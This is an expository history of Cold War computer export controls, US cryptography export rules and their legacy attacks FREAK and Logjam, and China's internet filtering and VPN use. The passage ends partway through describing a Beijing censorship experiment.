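The CIA gave nine main reasons for the Soviet lag in computing, including central planning, secrecy between institutes, production quotas that rewarded quantity over quality, weak incentives to take risks, and officials' fear that computers could help opponents of the state. Western export controls were not among the nine. If the CIA was right, the Soviet Union would have been well behind even if it could have bought anything it wanted.

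There is also evidence that access to Western equipment made a difference. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that the Western lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to four to six years in 1985, and attributed most of the change to Western machinery. The Office wanted tighter controls, so it had a reason to stress the danger, but the CIA's estimate for microprocessors was also four to six years. The CIA also expected that new Western factories or production know-how could narrow particular gaps, at least for a time. If this is right, the controls let through a lot of useful technology, but stricter ones would have kept the Soviet Union further behind.

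The controls worked best for supercomputers, the fastest machines of their day, because there were so few of them. Cray Research, the leading American maker, delivered roughly 60 between 1976 and 1984, and officials could track 60 machines far more easily than 100,000 PDP-11s. The Soviet Union still had no comparable machine when the CIA wrote its report, nine years after Cray delivered its first. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main producers, agreed to coordinate their sales of supercomputers to other countries.

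Controls on smaller machines probably did less to protect Western security. The CIA thought that the Soviet military had enough computers for its most important projects and that the shortages fell on other users. But it believed that the lack of fast machines had delayed or weakened systems that needed them, such as ballistic missile defence.

In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) write that the effect of CoCom became clear when the Soviet bloc collapsed and the West saw how poor the bloc's technology was. That evidence is weak, because a badly run industry would also have produced poor technology. The controls probably lengthened a lag that would have existed anyway, especially in the fastest machines, but nobody can say by how many years.

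### Measuring computers by speed

CoCom ended in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia, and its members cannot veto each other's sales. The United States kept its own controls on fast computers, now mainly to stop countries such as Russia and China from using the computers for weapons.

American rules defined a controlled computer by its "composite theoretical performance" in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) sets out the calculation:

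1. Work out how fast each processor calculates from the time it takes to do basic arithmetic. For a simple processor that does only fixed-point arithmetic, the rate is 1 / (3 × t), where t is the time for one addition in microseconds. If an addition takes 0.01 microseconds, the rate is about 33 MTOPS.
2. Adjust this rate for word length, the number of bits the processor handles at once.
3. Combine the figures for all the processors in the machine.

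The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, pointed out that MTOPS measured raw speed, not how well a machine did a given job. A fixed threshold also went out of date quickly because ordinary computers kept getting faster.

| Date | Licence required above | Who the limit applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | most foreign buyers |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | most foreign buyers |
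| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS (2,000 for military buyers) | countries such as Russia and China |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS (6,500 for military buyers from early 2000) | countries such as Russia and China |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | countries such as Russia and China |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | countries such as Russia and China |
| March 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | countries such as Russia and China |

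The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. Desktop computers with Intel's Pentium III chip reached about 1,300 MTOPS in 1999, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Relaxes Export Controls on Supercomputers*. That was nearly seven times the 1992 limit for a supercomputer. By 2004 most new desktops had between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS.

Apple used the outdated limits in its advertising. When it launched the Power Mac G4 in 1999, its co-founder Steve Jobs said that the government classed the machine as a supercomputer and barred its export to more than 50 countries. Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"* describes a television advertisement that showed the computer surrounded by tanks, presented it as a weapon and called Pentium PCs "harmless".

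The Commerce Department controlled fast computers as civilian goods with military uses, so the "weapon" label was wrong. The export ban was also less strict than Jobs suggested. Since July 1999, civilian buyers in countries such as Russia and China had needed a licence only for machines above 12,300 MTOPS. But under a 1997 law, exporters had to notify the government before selling these countries anything above 2,000 MTOPS, and officials had ten days to object. President Clinton had already announced an increase in the notification level to 6,500 MTOPS, but the law required a six-month wait. The G4 presumably fell between 2,000 and 6,500 MTOPS and came out during the wait.

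### Clusters and government audits

*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a study the Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned to help them set the limits, concluded that some fast computers were impossible to control effectively. GAO was less pessimistic in its 1998 testimony, *Export Controls*. It found that American manufacturers had reported no sales lost to foreign competitors in countries such as Russia and China, and that these countries could not freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere. A few makers in allied countries still had most of the market, as they had under CoCom.

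Even so, enforcement was difficult. Russia reportedly evaded the licensing rules to get 16 IBM computers for Arzamas-16, the laboratory where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. Russia agreed to move them to a commercial centre only after two years of negotiations. A Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer without a licence to a Chinese military research institute in Changsha. The computer went back to the United States in 1997. The 1997 law required American officials to check on computers above 2,000 MTOPS after delivery to such countries. By January 2002 about 700 inspections were overdue, some of them for machines that were no longer fast enough to control.

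By then buyers could also get around the limit by linking ordinary computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the system ineffective because people had built clusters with up to about 70,000 MTOPS from uncontrolled parts, two and a half times the limit of 28,000. The speeds of 22 Pentium III desktops added up to more than the limit, though a real cluster loses some speed moving data between machines. Officials at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters were easier to build than to run, because users had to do by hand much of what a manufacturer's software would do. The limit therefore made high-speed computing less convenient for a weapons laboratory but could not prevent it.

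The government sometimes raised the limits too early. It justified the jump to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium chips would soon be widely available. In 2002 GAO surveyed ten companies and found that only Unisys had such a system, according to IT World Canada. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for a more thorough analysis to justify the change.

In December 2005 the Wassenaar members replaced MTOPS with a measure based on trillions of high-precision calculations per second. The new unit suited modern processors better, but limits would still need raising as computers improved. The same problem returned when the United States restricted AI chips in 2022.

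## United States export controls on cryptography, 1976–2000

Between the 1970s and 2000 the United States restricted exports of encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Customs officers could inspect the fast computers that the United States also restricted, but by the 1990s encryption was increasingly software, which anyone with a copy could duplicate and send abroad over a telephone line. Officials feared that foreign governments, terrorists and drug dealers would use encryption to hide their messages, though most people who wanted it were protecting payments, business records or private letters.

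### Keys and key length

An encryption program combines a message with a key, a string of ones and zeros. If the program has no mathematical weakness, an eavesdropper has to try one key after another until the message turns into readable text. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has 2^40 possibilities, or about 1.1 trillion. At one million keys a second, trying them all takes about 12.7 days. With 16 more bits, a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long, or about 2,280 years. On average, the eavesdropper finds the key halfway through the search.

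| Key length | Possible keys | Full search at 1 million keys a second | Full search at 88 billion keys a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 12.7 days | 12.5 seconds |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2,280 years | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 580,000 years | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 10^25 years | 10^20 years |

Amateurs could search nearly one million keys a second by the mid-1990s. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, at the French research institute INRIA, decrypted an order form sent to the browser company Netscape under an invented name and encrypted with a 40-bit key. Using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers, he tried roughly 800,000 keys a second and found the right one in eight days, after testing a little more than half of the possibilities. The following January a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the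 same in eight days with a single $83,000 computer. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study requested by Congress, describes both cases.

The second speed in the table was reached by a machine that EFF, a digital rights group, built for less than $250,000. In July 1998 it found a 56-bit key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. An average search would have taken 4.7 days. According to EFF, American officials had been saying that governments could not read messages encrypted with 56-bit keys, or that reading one message would occupy a multimillion-dollar network for months.

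EFF's *Cracking DES* describes a second attempt to break DES in January 1999, when volunteers around the world added their computers to EFF's machine. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* reports that a 56-bit key was broken in 22 hours 15 minutes in July 1998, but it seems to have combined the two attempts.

Even with long keys, two strangers need a way to agree on a key when somebody may be listening. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published one in 1976. Suppose the two sides openly agree on the numbers 23 and 5. The first secretly picks 6, works out 5^6, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The second secretly picks 15, does the same and sends 19. The first then raises 19 to the power 6, the second raises 8 to the power 15, and after dividing by 23 both get a remainder of 2, which is their shared key. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 8 and 19, but has to work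 out one of the secret numbers to get the key. That is easy with 23, but no ordinary computer can do it in a useful time if 23 is replaced by a prime number hundreds of digits long.

This was the beginning of public-key cryptography, which secures most payments on the internet. Its keys have to be much longer than 56 bits because there are quicker ways to break them than trying every possible key.

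### Researchers and the 56-bit standard

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had nearly all the American expertise in cryptography. It tried to keep some control over academic work. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) recounts how an NSA employee unofficially warned an engineers' association that a conference talk by Stanford researchers, including Hellman, could break the export laws. The researchers consulted the university's lawyers, and the talk went ahead. The NSA also obtained a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but the order did not last.

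The National Security Agency (NSA) hoped that a study group of university representatives would recommend legal restraints on publishing. The group proposed only that researchers could choose to send the NSA their papers before publication. This arrangement began in 1980, and by 1996 the NSA had asked for only a few changes.

The NSA had more influence over a standard that the government was preparing for its own unclassified data. IBM had designed a cipher with a 128-bit key, but after discussions with the NSA, the version that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977 had 56 bits. Critics suspected that the NSA had weakened the cipher on purpose, and the shorter key certainly made it easier to break by trying every possible key. But some of the agency's other changes seem to have protected DES against a method of attack that few people outside the NSA knew about at the time.

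Diffie later became a leading critic of the controls. He and the mathematician Susan Landau argue in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2005) that once officials saw they could not control research, they turned to export rules to control which products companies sold.

### Encryption on the munitions list

The United States had two lists of controlled exports. The State Department ran the munitions list, for goods that were "inherently military in character", and the Commerce Department ran a list of civilian goods with military uses. Until 1983 all encryption was on the munitions list and every export needed its own licence. The NSA advised on licensing decisions.

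Exporters faced much stricter rules for products on the munitions list, which the State Department administered, than for those the Commerce Department controlled. Commerce had to decide within 120 days and consider whether foreign companies sold an equivalent product, and its refusals could be challenged in court. State had no deadline, did not have to consider foreign competitors, and could keep its reasons secret. It also required exporters to name the final customer, which was awkward for software companies that sold through shops and resellers.

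From 1983 the government relaxed the rules in stages. The Commerce Department took over control of products that only confirmed a user's identity or showed that nobody had altered a file. Banks could get encryption of any strength for financial transactions. The State Department usually let American companies use stronger products in their foreign branches, although one company told the Council's committee that it had waited more than a year for what officials had called a "rubber-stamp" approval.

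The most important concession came in 1992, when ordinary software became eligible to move to the Commerce Department's list if it used one of two ciphers from the company RSA Data Security with a 40-bit key. Public keys used to exchange the 40-bit keys could be no longer than 512 bits. To check the software, the State Department sent its maker a key and some test data, then compared the software's output with the correct output. The Council's committee could find no technical analysis behind the 40-bit limit and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

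The controls also covered programs that contained no encryption but let users add their own encryption module. The government treated these programs as munitions. One large software company avoided building its products in separate modules because a foreign customer might have replaced one of them.

The internet made it unclear what counted as an export. In 1994 the State Department described to a lawyer two lawful ways to post encryption software online. The computer could refuse connections from outside the United States and Canada, or the owner could keep the software in a folder whose name changed every few minutes and display the current name beside a notice saying that only Americans and Canadians could use it. The second method relied on foreigners obeying the notice. Americans needed a temporary export licence to take encryption abroad on a laptop until 1996, when the government issued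 an exemption it had promised two years earlier.

### The Clipper chip and spare keys

In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that would encrypt calls with DES. Officials worried that a mass market in such devices would make wiretaps useless. In April 1993 the White House instead proposed the Clipper chip, which used a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. Under this arrangement, known as key escrow, two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority to listen to a call could get both halves and decrypt it.

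An 80-bit key takes about 17 million times as long to search as a 56-bit one, so the Clipper chip offered better protection than DES against everyone except the American government. Nearly all the written comments opposed the chip, but the government adopted it as a voluntary standard in February 1994. AT&T put the chip in its telephone. In May, the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that a flaw in the system let users keep the encryption and disable the government's access (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, *Doomed to Repeat History*, 2015). Few buyers wanted the chip after that.

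The government never tried to ban other kinds of encryption at home. But American companies earned about half their revenue abroad, so officials could use the export rules to press them to build spare keys into their products. In 1995 officials offered to ease exports of software with keys of up to 64 bits if a suitable third party held copies of the keys.

President Clinton made a larger offer in the autumn of 1996. He moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, but excused Commerce from its usual duty to consider foreign competition and gave the Justice Department a vote on policy. Companies could export products with keys of any length if they included "key recovery", as officials now called key escrow. For two years, companies could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if they promised to develop it. Diffie and Landau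 note that State Department licensing staff moved to Commerce along with the work, which made people doubt that much would change.

Few customers wanted key recovery. A company might want a spare key to its stored files in case an employee lost one, but nobody needed a spare key to a telephone call that had ended. Even police forces were reluctant to use radios with escrowed keys because reception could cut out for as long as ten seconds, according to a government memo quoted in *Strong Cryptography* (Reinhold 1999), a paper for the free-market Cato Institute. In September 1998, two months after EFF broke DES, the government stopped requiring exporters to promise key recovery and allowed 56-bit exports to nearly every country after a single review.

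### Phil Zimmermann and PGP

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer with no previous experience in cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. It combined several well-known ciphers and used keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Zimmermann distributed it on disks and warned people not to use it outside the United States. Someone else then posted it to an internet discussion group, and it spread around the world.

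By 1993 Zimmermann was the target of a criminal investigation. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year, and the Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining why. Reinhold thinks prosecutors could not work out who had exported the program. Diffie and Landau point instead to MIT Press, which had published PGP's source code as a book in a typeface that a scanner could easily read. The government did not challenge the book, and a jury might have wondered why the same code was legal on paper but criminal on a disk. Both explanations fit the public facts, and prosecutors may have had both problems in mind.

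The Council's committee explained that officials cared about a free program that any foreign spy could have written because 20 million copies abroad might threaten national security, even though two would not. The law did not mention the number of users, so officials could act against a growing user base only by treating each copy as an arms export.

### Printed code and free speech

The First Amendment protects speech and the press, and officials were wary of banning books. Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, a standard textbook, contained printed encryption programs and came with a disk of the same code. When Philip Karn, an engineer, asked for a ruling, the State Department let him export the book but not the disk. Cryptographers mocked the decision, and one pointed out that terrorists could type in the code from the book.

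The committee explained the government's argument without endorsing it. Officials did not expect any one barrier to stop an enemy, but they thought each extra step, such as typing in the code, would cause some people to give up or make mistakes. This reasoning applied well to samizdat, because each new batch of copies took another typist hours of work, but once one person had typed in a program, everyone else could copy the file.

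Others also took advantage of the looser rules for printed material. EFF published the design of its code-breaking machine only on paper, because putting it on the internet might have been a crime. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned a later version of PGP from printed books that had left the United States legally.

Three men challenged the controls in court. A federal judge in Washington dismissed Karn's case in March 1996. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish and discuss his encryption algorithm without asking for a licence, sued in February 1995, and Judge Marilyn Patel ruled the next year that source code was speech. Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, sued because he wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law.

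The disagreement was over what source code is, since a programmer can read it to learn how a method works and a computer can turn it into a working program in seconds. President Clinton's 1996 order justified the controls by what the software could do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, the outcome of each case generally depended on whether the judges saw the software mainly as expression or as a tool.

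In May 1999 the federal appeals court for the western states agreed with Bernstein that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech before publication. The court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government changed the rules. Junger lost at first, but in April 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code and sent his case back to the lower court. The Supreme Court never considered the question.

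### The government's case

Senior intelligence officials told the Council's committee that they expected encryption to spread and knew they would lose access to messages in the long run. They wanted to delay this. Licensing also gave the NSA a detailed view of new products before they went on sale and a chance to influence them.

The 40-bit limit makes sense if the NSA wanted to read large numbers of messages. EFF's machine would have needed about six seconds on average to find a 40-bit key, so it could have opened around 14,000 messages a day, compared with about 77 a year with 56-bit keys. With the longer keys, an agency could therefore have read messages from only a few chosen targets, unless it spent far more than EFF did.

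Even 40-bit encryption would have hindered interception if everyone had used it. Diffie and Landau explain that an interception system must select messages to record within a fraction of a second. If few people encrypt, the system can record every encrypted message, because encryption itself is a sign that a message may be interesting, but if many people do, the recordings fill the agency's disks. Officials therefore had a reason to discourage weak encryption in popular products as well as strong encryption in specialised ones.

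The export controls could slow the use of encryption worldwide because American companies made the products that most people used. More than half of the world's sales of information technology came from the United States. A Commerce Department and NSA study in January 1996 found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in. Foreigners could buy separate encryption programs, but these were less convenient, and most people would not bother with them. A National Research Council committee concluded that the controls had done a good deal to slow the spread of encryption.

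The committee did not fully accept the government's case. Supporters of the controls pointed out that a significant share of intercepted traffic was unencrypted. But few Americans used encryption either, although they could lawfully buy any kind, so the committee thought that lack of interest in security was probably part of the reason so much traffic was unencrypted. The comparison is imperfect because the export rules also weakened the products that Americans bought. The FBI itself told the committee that the controls "may well have slowed" sales of encryption products in the United States.

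The controls largely did not affect the major powers, which made their own codes. Reinhold asked why drug dealers who ran private airlines and bribed judges would be unable to get a free program. The controls probably did little against such people if they were careful. They must have worked better against the many officials, companies and criminals abroad who used whatever came with their computers. The amount of useful intelligence this preserved is secret, so nobody outside the agencies can compare it with the costs.

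Diffie and Landau, who opposed the export controls, judge that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Because it was in their interest to call it a failure throughout, their judgment is better evidence than the government's own praise. In 1996, a National Research Council committee concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and recommended keeping some controls but making products with DES easy to export. Many of its sixteen members were former officials, and thirteen had clearance to see secret material.

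### Foreign products and lost sales

Critics of the controls often cited counts of foreign encryption products. In 1997 a running survey by Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, listed 656 products from 29 foreign countries, compared with 963 American ones. In June 1999 researchers at George Washington University found more than 800 foreign products from 35 countries. At least 167 of these, about one in five, had strong encryption.

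The counts show how many products were available, but not how good they were or how many people used them. By 1996 Trusted Information Systems had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained fewer than 10 per cent of the products. The Council's committee read some of the brochures and found bad design in several. One British program accepted keys of a single letter. A manual for another foreign product suggested that a user named Bill might choose "billbum". The committee had no reason to think that American programs of the same kind were any better on average.

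Estimates of lost revenue varied even more.

| Estimate from | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| National Computer Security Association | $160 million | known losses in 1993 |
| Business Software Alliance, 1993 | $6–9 billion | revenue "at risk" because companies could not sell DES-strength software worldwide |
| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | $3–6 billion | yearly sales of encryption products at risk in 2000 |
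| Computer Systems Policy Project, 1995 | $30–60 billion | yearly sales of related computer systems at risk in 2000 |
| Economic Strategy Institute, 1998 | $35–96 billion | losses to the whole economy by 2002 |

The Software Publishers Association passed on the smallest figure to the Council's committee. Like the Business Software Alliance and the Computer Systems Policy Project, it represented companies that wanted looser rules. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, counted lost sales, slower growth in other industries, and savings that companies would miss. These studies measured such different things that averaging their figures would mean little.

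The committee could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It thought a few hundred million dollars a year was a safe minimum, and expected that figure to grow. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a lost sale. A foreign customer who never asks an American company for a price may be put off by the export rules, or may just find American products expensive. If a customer rejects a word processor because of its weak encryption, the seller loses the whole price of the word processor, although the encryption was a small part of it.

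The Software Publishers Association told the committee that one company had lost a third of its revenue because it could not sell DES products to a foreign firm. When an American bank wanted encryption for its branch in China, the NSA had no objection to the sale, but the State Department delayed the licence over China's human rights record. Encryption was on the munitions list, so sanctions against arms sales applied to it too. A Swiss company got the contract.

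Licence statistics understated the burden. As with CoCom, companies tended not to apply when they expected a refusal. Officials told the committee that they approved nearly every application and decided within weeks. Companies replied that the slow part was the negotiation beforehand, when the NSA told them what they would have to change.

The export controls weakened security for Americans. Companies that made two versions of a product had to support both, and often had to make them work together. Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit keys in American shops, but anyone could download the 40-bit version, and far more Americans used that one. Microsoft planned to ship a version of Windows NT worldwide with a 40-bit module, which Americans could replace if they knew how.

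### Why the government gave way

The internet did most to strengthen opposition to the controls. Until the early 1990s the main private customers for encryption were banks, which already had an exemption. Once people wanted to shop online and companies wanted to connect their offices, almost every software company had a reason to oppose the controls.

Open-source software, which anyone can read, change and pass on, weakened enforcement at about the same time. Licensing depends on a company that applies for the licence and can be held responsible for violations, which was much harder to do with volunteers in several countries. If an American open-source program was exported without encryption, foreign programmers could add it themselves.

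American diplomats tried to get other countries to impose the same rules. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's successor, agreed to control mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits. But each country decided how to apply the agreement, and some crypto-exporting countries, such as Israel and South Africa, were not members. Then a report for the European Parliament drew attention to ECHELON, an American and British system for intercepting commercial communications. Many Europeans suspected that ECHELON served American businesses. According to Diffie and Landau, governments with very different policies now agreed that they needed strong encryption to protect themselves from American spying.

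Five House committees also passed versions of a bill to loosen the controls, though two of them made theirs much more restrictive. In September 1999, before the full House could vote, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would loosen the controls itself. The administration thus kept the power to tighten them again later, which a new law might have taken away. Gore was also running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley.

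Some parts of the government now wanted the change. The armed forces hoped to save money by buying commercial software, but companies would not build strong security into products they could not export. The intelligence agencies had lost some of their enthusiasm for the government's proposals. Officials had talked mostly about criminals to win public support, so the proposals increasingly suited police with a court order for one suspect. The NSA wanted to sift foreign communications in bulk, and key escrow under court supervision did little to help with that.

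It is hard to say which pressure was decisive, because most of them occurred together in 1998 and 1999. The court cases alone would probably not have forced such a broad change, since the government could have exempted source code and kept its limits on finished products. Growing demand for encryption seems the best explanation, because it gave companies, Congress and foreign governments a reason to act at the same time.

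Diffie and Landau's *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* points out that the NSA approved the new rules knowing that it would lose access to some traffic. After the attacks of 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he dropped the idea within weeks.

### The rules of 2000 and what remains

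The rules of 14 January 2000 removed key length as the main test. A company could export encryption of any strength to private customers after one technical review, except to seven countries that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism. It could ship the product 30 days after asking for the review. "Retail" products, which were widely available and hard for buyers to modify, could also go to foreign governments. Large routers and other equipment for national networks did not count as retail, so selling it to governments still required a licence. People who posted open-source encryption online only had to tell the Commerce Department.

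In October the government relaxed the controls further for exports to the fifteen members of the European Union and eight other countries, including Japan and Australia. Companies could ship to any customer there, including governments, as soon as they had notified the department.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration still handled 1,094 licence applications in the year to September 2000, 37 per cent fewer than the year before, according to its *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). It approved 842, refused nine and sent 243 back without a decision. The bureau maintained that the controls still worked because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption, but admitted that open-source products were harder to control than commercial ones.

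Much of this system still exists. Encryption remains on the Commerce Department's export control list, and exporters must submit some products for review or report on them, but most consumer software needs no licence. Restrictions remain on sales to embargoed countries and on some specialised equipment for foreign governments. In 2021 the department stopped asking people to notify it about open-source code that uses standard encryption methods.

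### FREAK and Logjam

The 512-bit limit caused security problems long after it ended. In the 1990s engineers built support for "export-grade" keys into the protocols that protect web connections, now called TLS, so that American products could meet the rules. Many websites still accepted these keys in 2015, when researchers published two ways to make modern browsers use them, even though those browsers no longer requested them.

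They announced the FREAK attack in March. Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, traces it to a bug in the software that Apple devices and many other products used for secure connections. The attacker has to sit between the user and the website, for example by controlling a wireless network. The attack then works like this:

1. The browser asks the website for a secure connection with a strong key.
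2. The attacker changes the request to ask for an export-grade key.
3. The website sends a 512-bit public key, signed to prove that it is genuine.
4. The browser should reject this key, because it did not ask for one, but the bug makes it accept.
5. The browser uses the weak key to send the secret that will protect the rest of the connection. The attacker, who has already broken the key, can now read and change everything.

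Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015) reports that when the flaw became public, 36.7 per cent of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates would supply such a key. Among the million most popular websites, the figure was 9.6 per cent. Operators soon reduced the share among all trusted servers to 6.5 per cent, but among the most popular sites it fell only to 8.5 per cent.

The second attack, Logjam, used a fault in the TLS protocol, so it could work even against a browser without bugs. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) explains that the website signs the numbers it sends for a Diffie–Hellman exchange, but not its choice between export-grade and normal strength. An attacker can therefore request the export-grade version from the website and pass the response to the browser as if it were normal strength.

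The attacker still has to find one of the secret numbers, like the 6 or the 15 in the small example with 23. Most of that work depends only on the prime number, and websites shared primes. Of the popular sites that accepted export-grade keys, 92 per cent used one of two 512-bit primes. The researchers spent a week on calculations for each prime, and could then break any connection that used it in about 70 seconds. The attack worked against 8.4 per cent of the million most popular sites. The makers of the main browsers responded by rejecting such short primes.

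Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, blames the export rules for weakening the protocols so much that people using modern encryption were harmed. That blame is fair for the original design, but not for everything that followed. After 2000, website operators could have switched off the old keys, but many left them on for 15 years because nothing seemed wrong. How much damage criminals did with either attack is unknown. Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015) suggests that FREAK would have been inconvenient for ordinary thieves but a cheap tool for a government.

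The NSA's website was among those that still accepted export-grade keys. Researchers broke its key for about $100, which let them insert their own content into the site but gave them no access to the agency's network.

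## China's internet filtering and VPN rules, 1998–2026

China was building a filter for its citizens' internet traffic while the United States was giving up its limits on encryption. The Ministry of Public Security began the Golden Shield project in 1998, when about two million Chinese people were online. The part that foreigners call the Great Firewall has blocked foreign websites at the border since 2003. The state controlled people's internet connections rather than which computers they could buy.

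### How the filter works

Traffic between China and other countries passes through a few international gateways, the cables and machines that join national networks. Jessica Batke, an editor at the online magazine ChinaFile, and the computer scientist Laura Edelson describe them in a long study of Chinese censorship. State-owned companies run all the gateways, and in 2018 two companies controlled more than 90 per cent of the routes in and out of the country, according to a study cited by Batke and Edelson, in *III. Network-Level Censorship*. The filter uses this chokepoint in several ways:

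- Blocking by address: every packet of data carries the numerical address of the website it is going to. The authorities load false information into the gateways so that banned addresses appear unreachable, and routers throw the packets away. In 2019 researchers found that this affected nearly 40,000 of the million most popular websites.
- Blocking by name: before a browser can load a newspaper's website, it has to look up the address that goes with the name. Machines near the border watch for these requests and answer the banned ones with a false address. Researchers who tested 600 million names found about a million blocked like this.
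- Inspection: similar machines search other packets for banned destinations, and sometimes for keywords, and interrupt the connection when they find one.

The inspection machines usually let the original packets through and examine copies, which takes less computing power than holding all traffic for inspection. They can still interfere because they are closer to the user than a foreign server is, so their false replies arrive first. If someone in Shanghai looks up a site whose server is 10,000 kilometres away, the real reply takes at least 100 milliseconds, because light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. A machine 200 kilometres away can deliver a false reply in little more than two milliseconds, and the user's computer ignores the real one when it arrives.

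Most of what people in China read online comes from within the country, so the border filter does not affect it. The government makes domestic platforms such as the messaging app WeChat and the microblogging site Weibo responsible for what their users post, and each company keeps its own list of banned terms. Officials can also refuse to register a website. ChinaFile's *Executive Summary* describes the platforms' duties, the border filter and offline punishments as three layers of control that are each imperfect but work well together. Users get around the platforms' rules with puns, historical allegories and pictures of text.

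### VPNs for firms and VPNs for everyone else

A virtual private network (VPN) encrypts a user's traffic and sends it to a server elsewhere, which fetches websites on the user's behalf. The filter can detect packets going to that server but not which websites the user is visiting. Foreign companies in China need VPNs for secure email and for online services that the filter blocks. Software engineers use them to share code with colleagues abroad, and researchers use them to reach Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers.

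The government approves some VPNs for business use, but officials can see which sites their users visit. Companies may not offer unapproved VPNs in Chinese app stores, and in 2017 the government began a crackdown on Chinese and foreign providers. Enforcement had been looser before then. The government shut off some services during the national parliament's session each March and let them work again afterwards, so it could presumably have blocked them all year.

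To block a VPN, China's censors have to find its servers. In 2009 they read the public list of servers for Tor, a free service run by volunteers, and blocked every address on it. By 2016 they were downloading each new version of Tor's software and blocking the server addresses in it before anyone in China could use them. To find servers that are not on any list, the filter looks for packets that seem too random to be ordinary traffic. It may then send the suspected server the kind of message a VPN user would send, and block the address if the server responds like a VPN.

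Popular services suffer most from this. Batke and Edelson report in *IV. Evading the Locknet* that Lantern, a foreign provider, had more than four million monthly users in China at the start of 2023 and fewer than half a million two years later. Smaller sellers have taken over some of the trade. They are called "airports" because they take customers abroad online, and they charge between 15 and 188 renminbi a month (about $2 to $26). Some customers may not know they are evading controls, because they have only bought a box that plays foreign television.

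### Control by inconvenience

A working VPN can cost $2 a month, so the filter cannot be stopping people who are determined to get around it. The political scientist Margaret Roberts argues that it does not have to, because internet users are impatient and even a short delay or a small fee puts many of them off, especially if they do not notice the censorship. They may take a slow foreign page for a bad connection. In 2020 researchers found that packets entering China, but not those leaving, were delayed or lost at the gateways. They doubted that the inspection machines were responsible, and suggested that either the government wanted foreign services to be slow or the state companies wanted to sell faster connections.

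*How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) supports the argument by comparing Twitter use in mainland China, where the site had been blocked since 2009, with use in Hong Kong, where it was freely available. From a sample of posts with a location attached, the paper estimates that about 160,000 people a day tweeted from the mainland in 2014, or 0.026 per cent of its internet users. The figure for Hong Kong was about 90,000, or 1.7 per cent, a share 65 times as large. The need for a VPN probably does not explain the whole gap, because Hong Kong also has a larger share of English speakers, and people join a social network when their friends are already on it.

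Yuyu Chen and David Yang, two economists, tested what happens when the inconvenience disappears. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran an experiment with university students in Beijing that began in late 2015 and lasted 18 months. Their 2018 working paper gives the number of students as 1,800. Some already used a VPN or something like it, and the researchers followed these separately. They assigned the others at random:

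- Some students got a free subscription to a fast tool for bypassing the filter, worth $25 a month.
- A random part of this group also got four months of encouragement. First they received newsletters about blocked news sites, and then four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer. The answers were on the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition.
- The rest formed the control group and got no tool. Some of them received the encouragement too, which let the researchers check whether the newsletters alone changed anybody's opinions.

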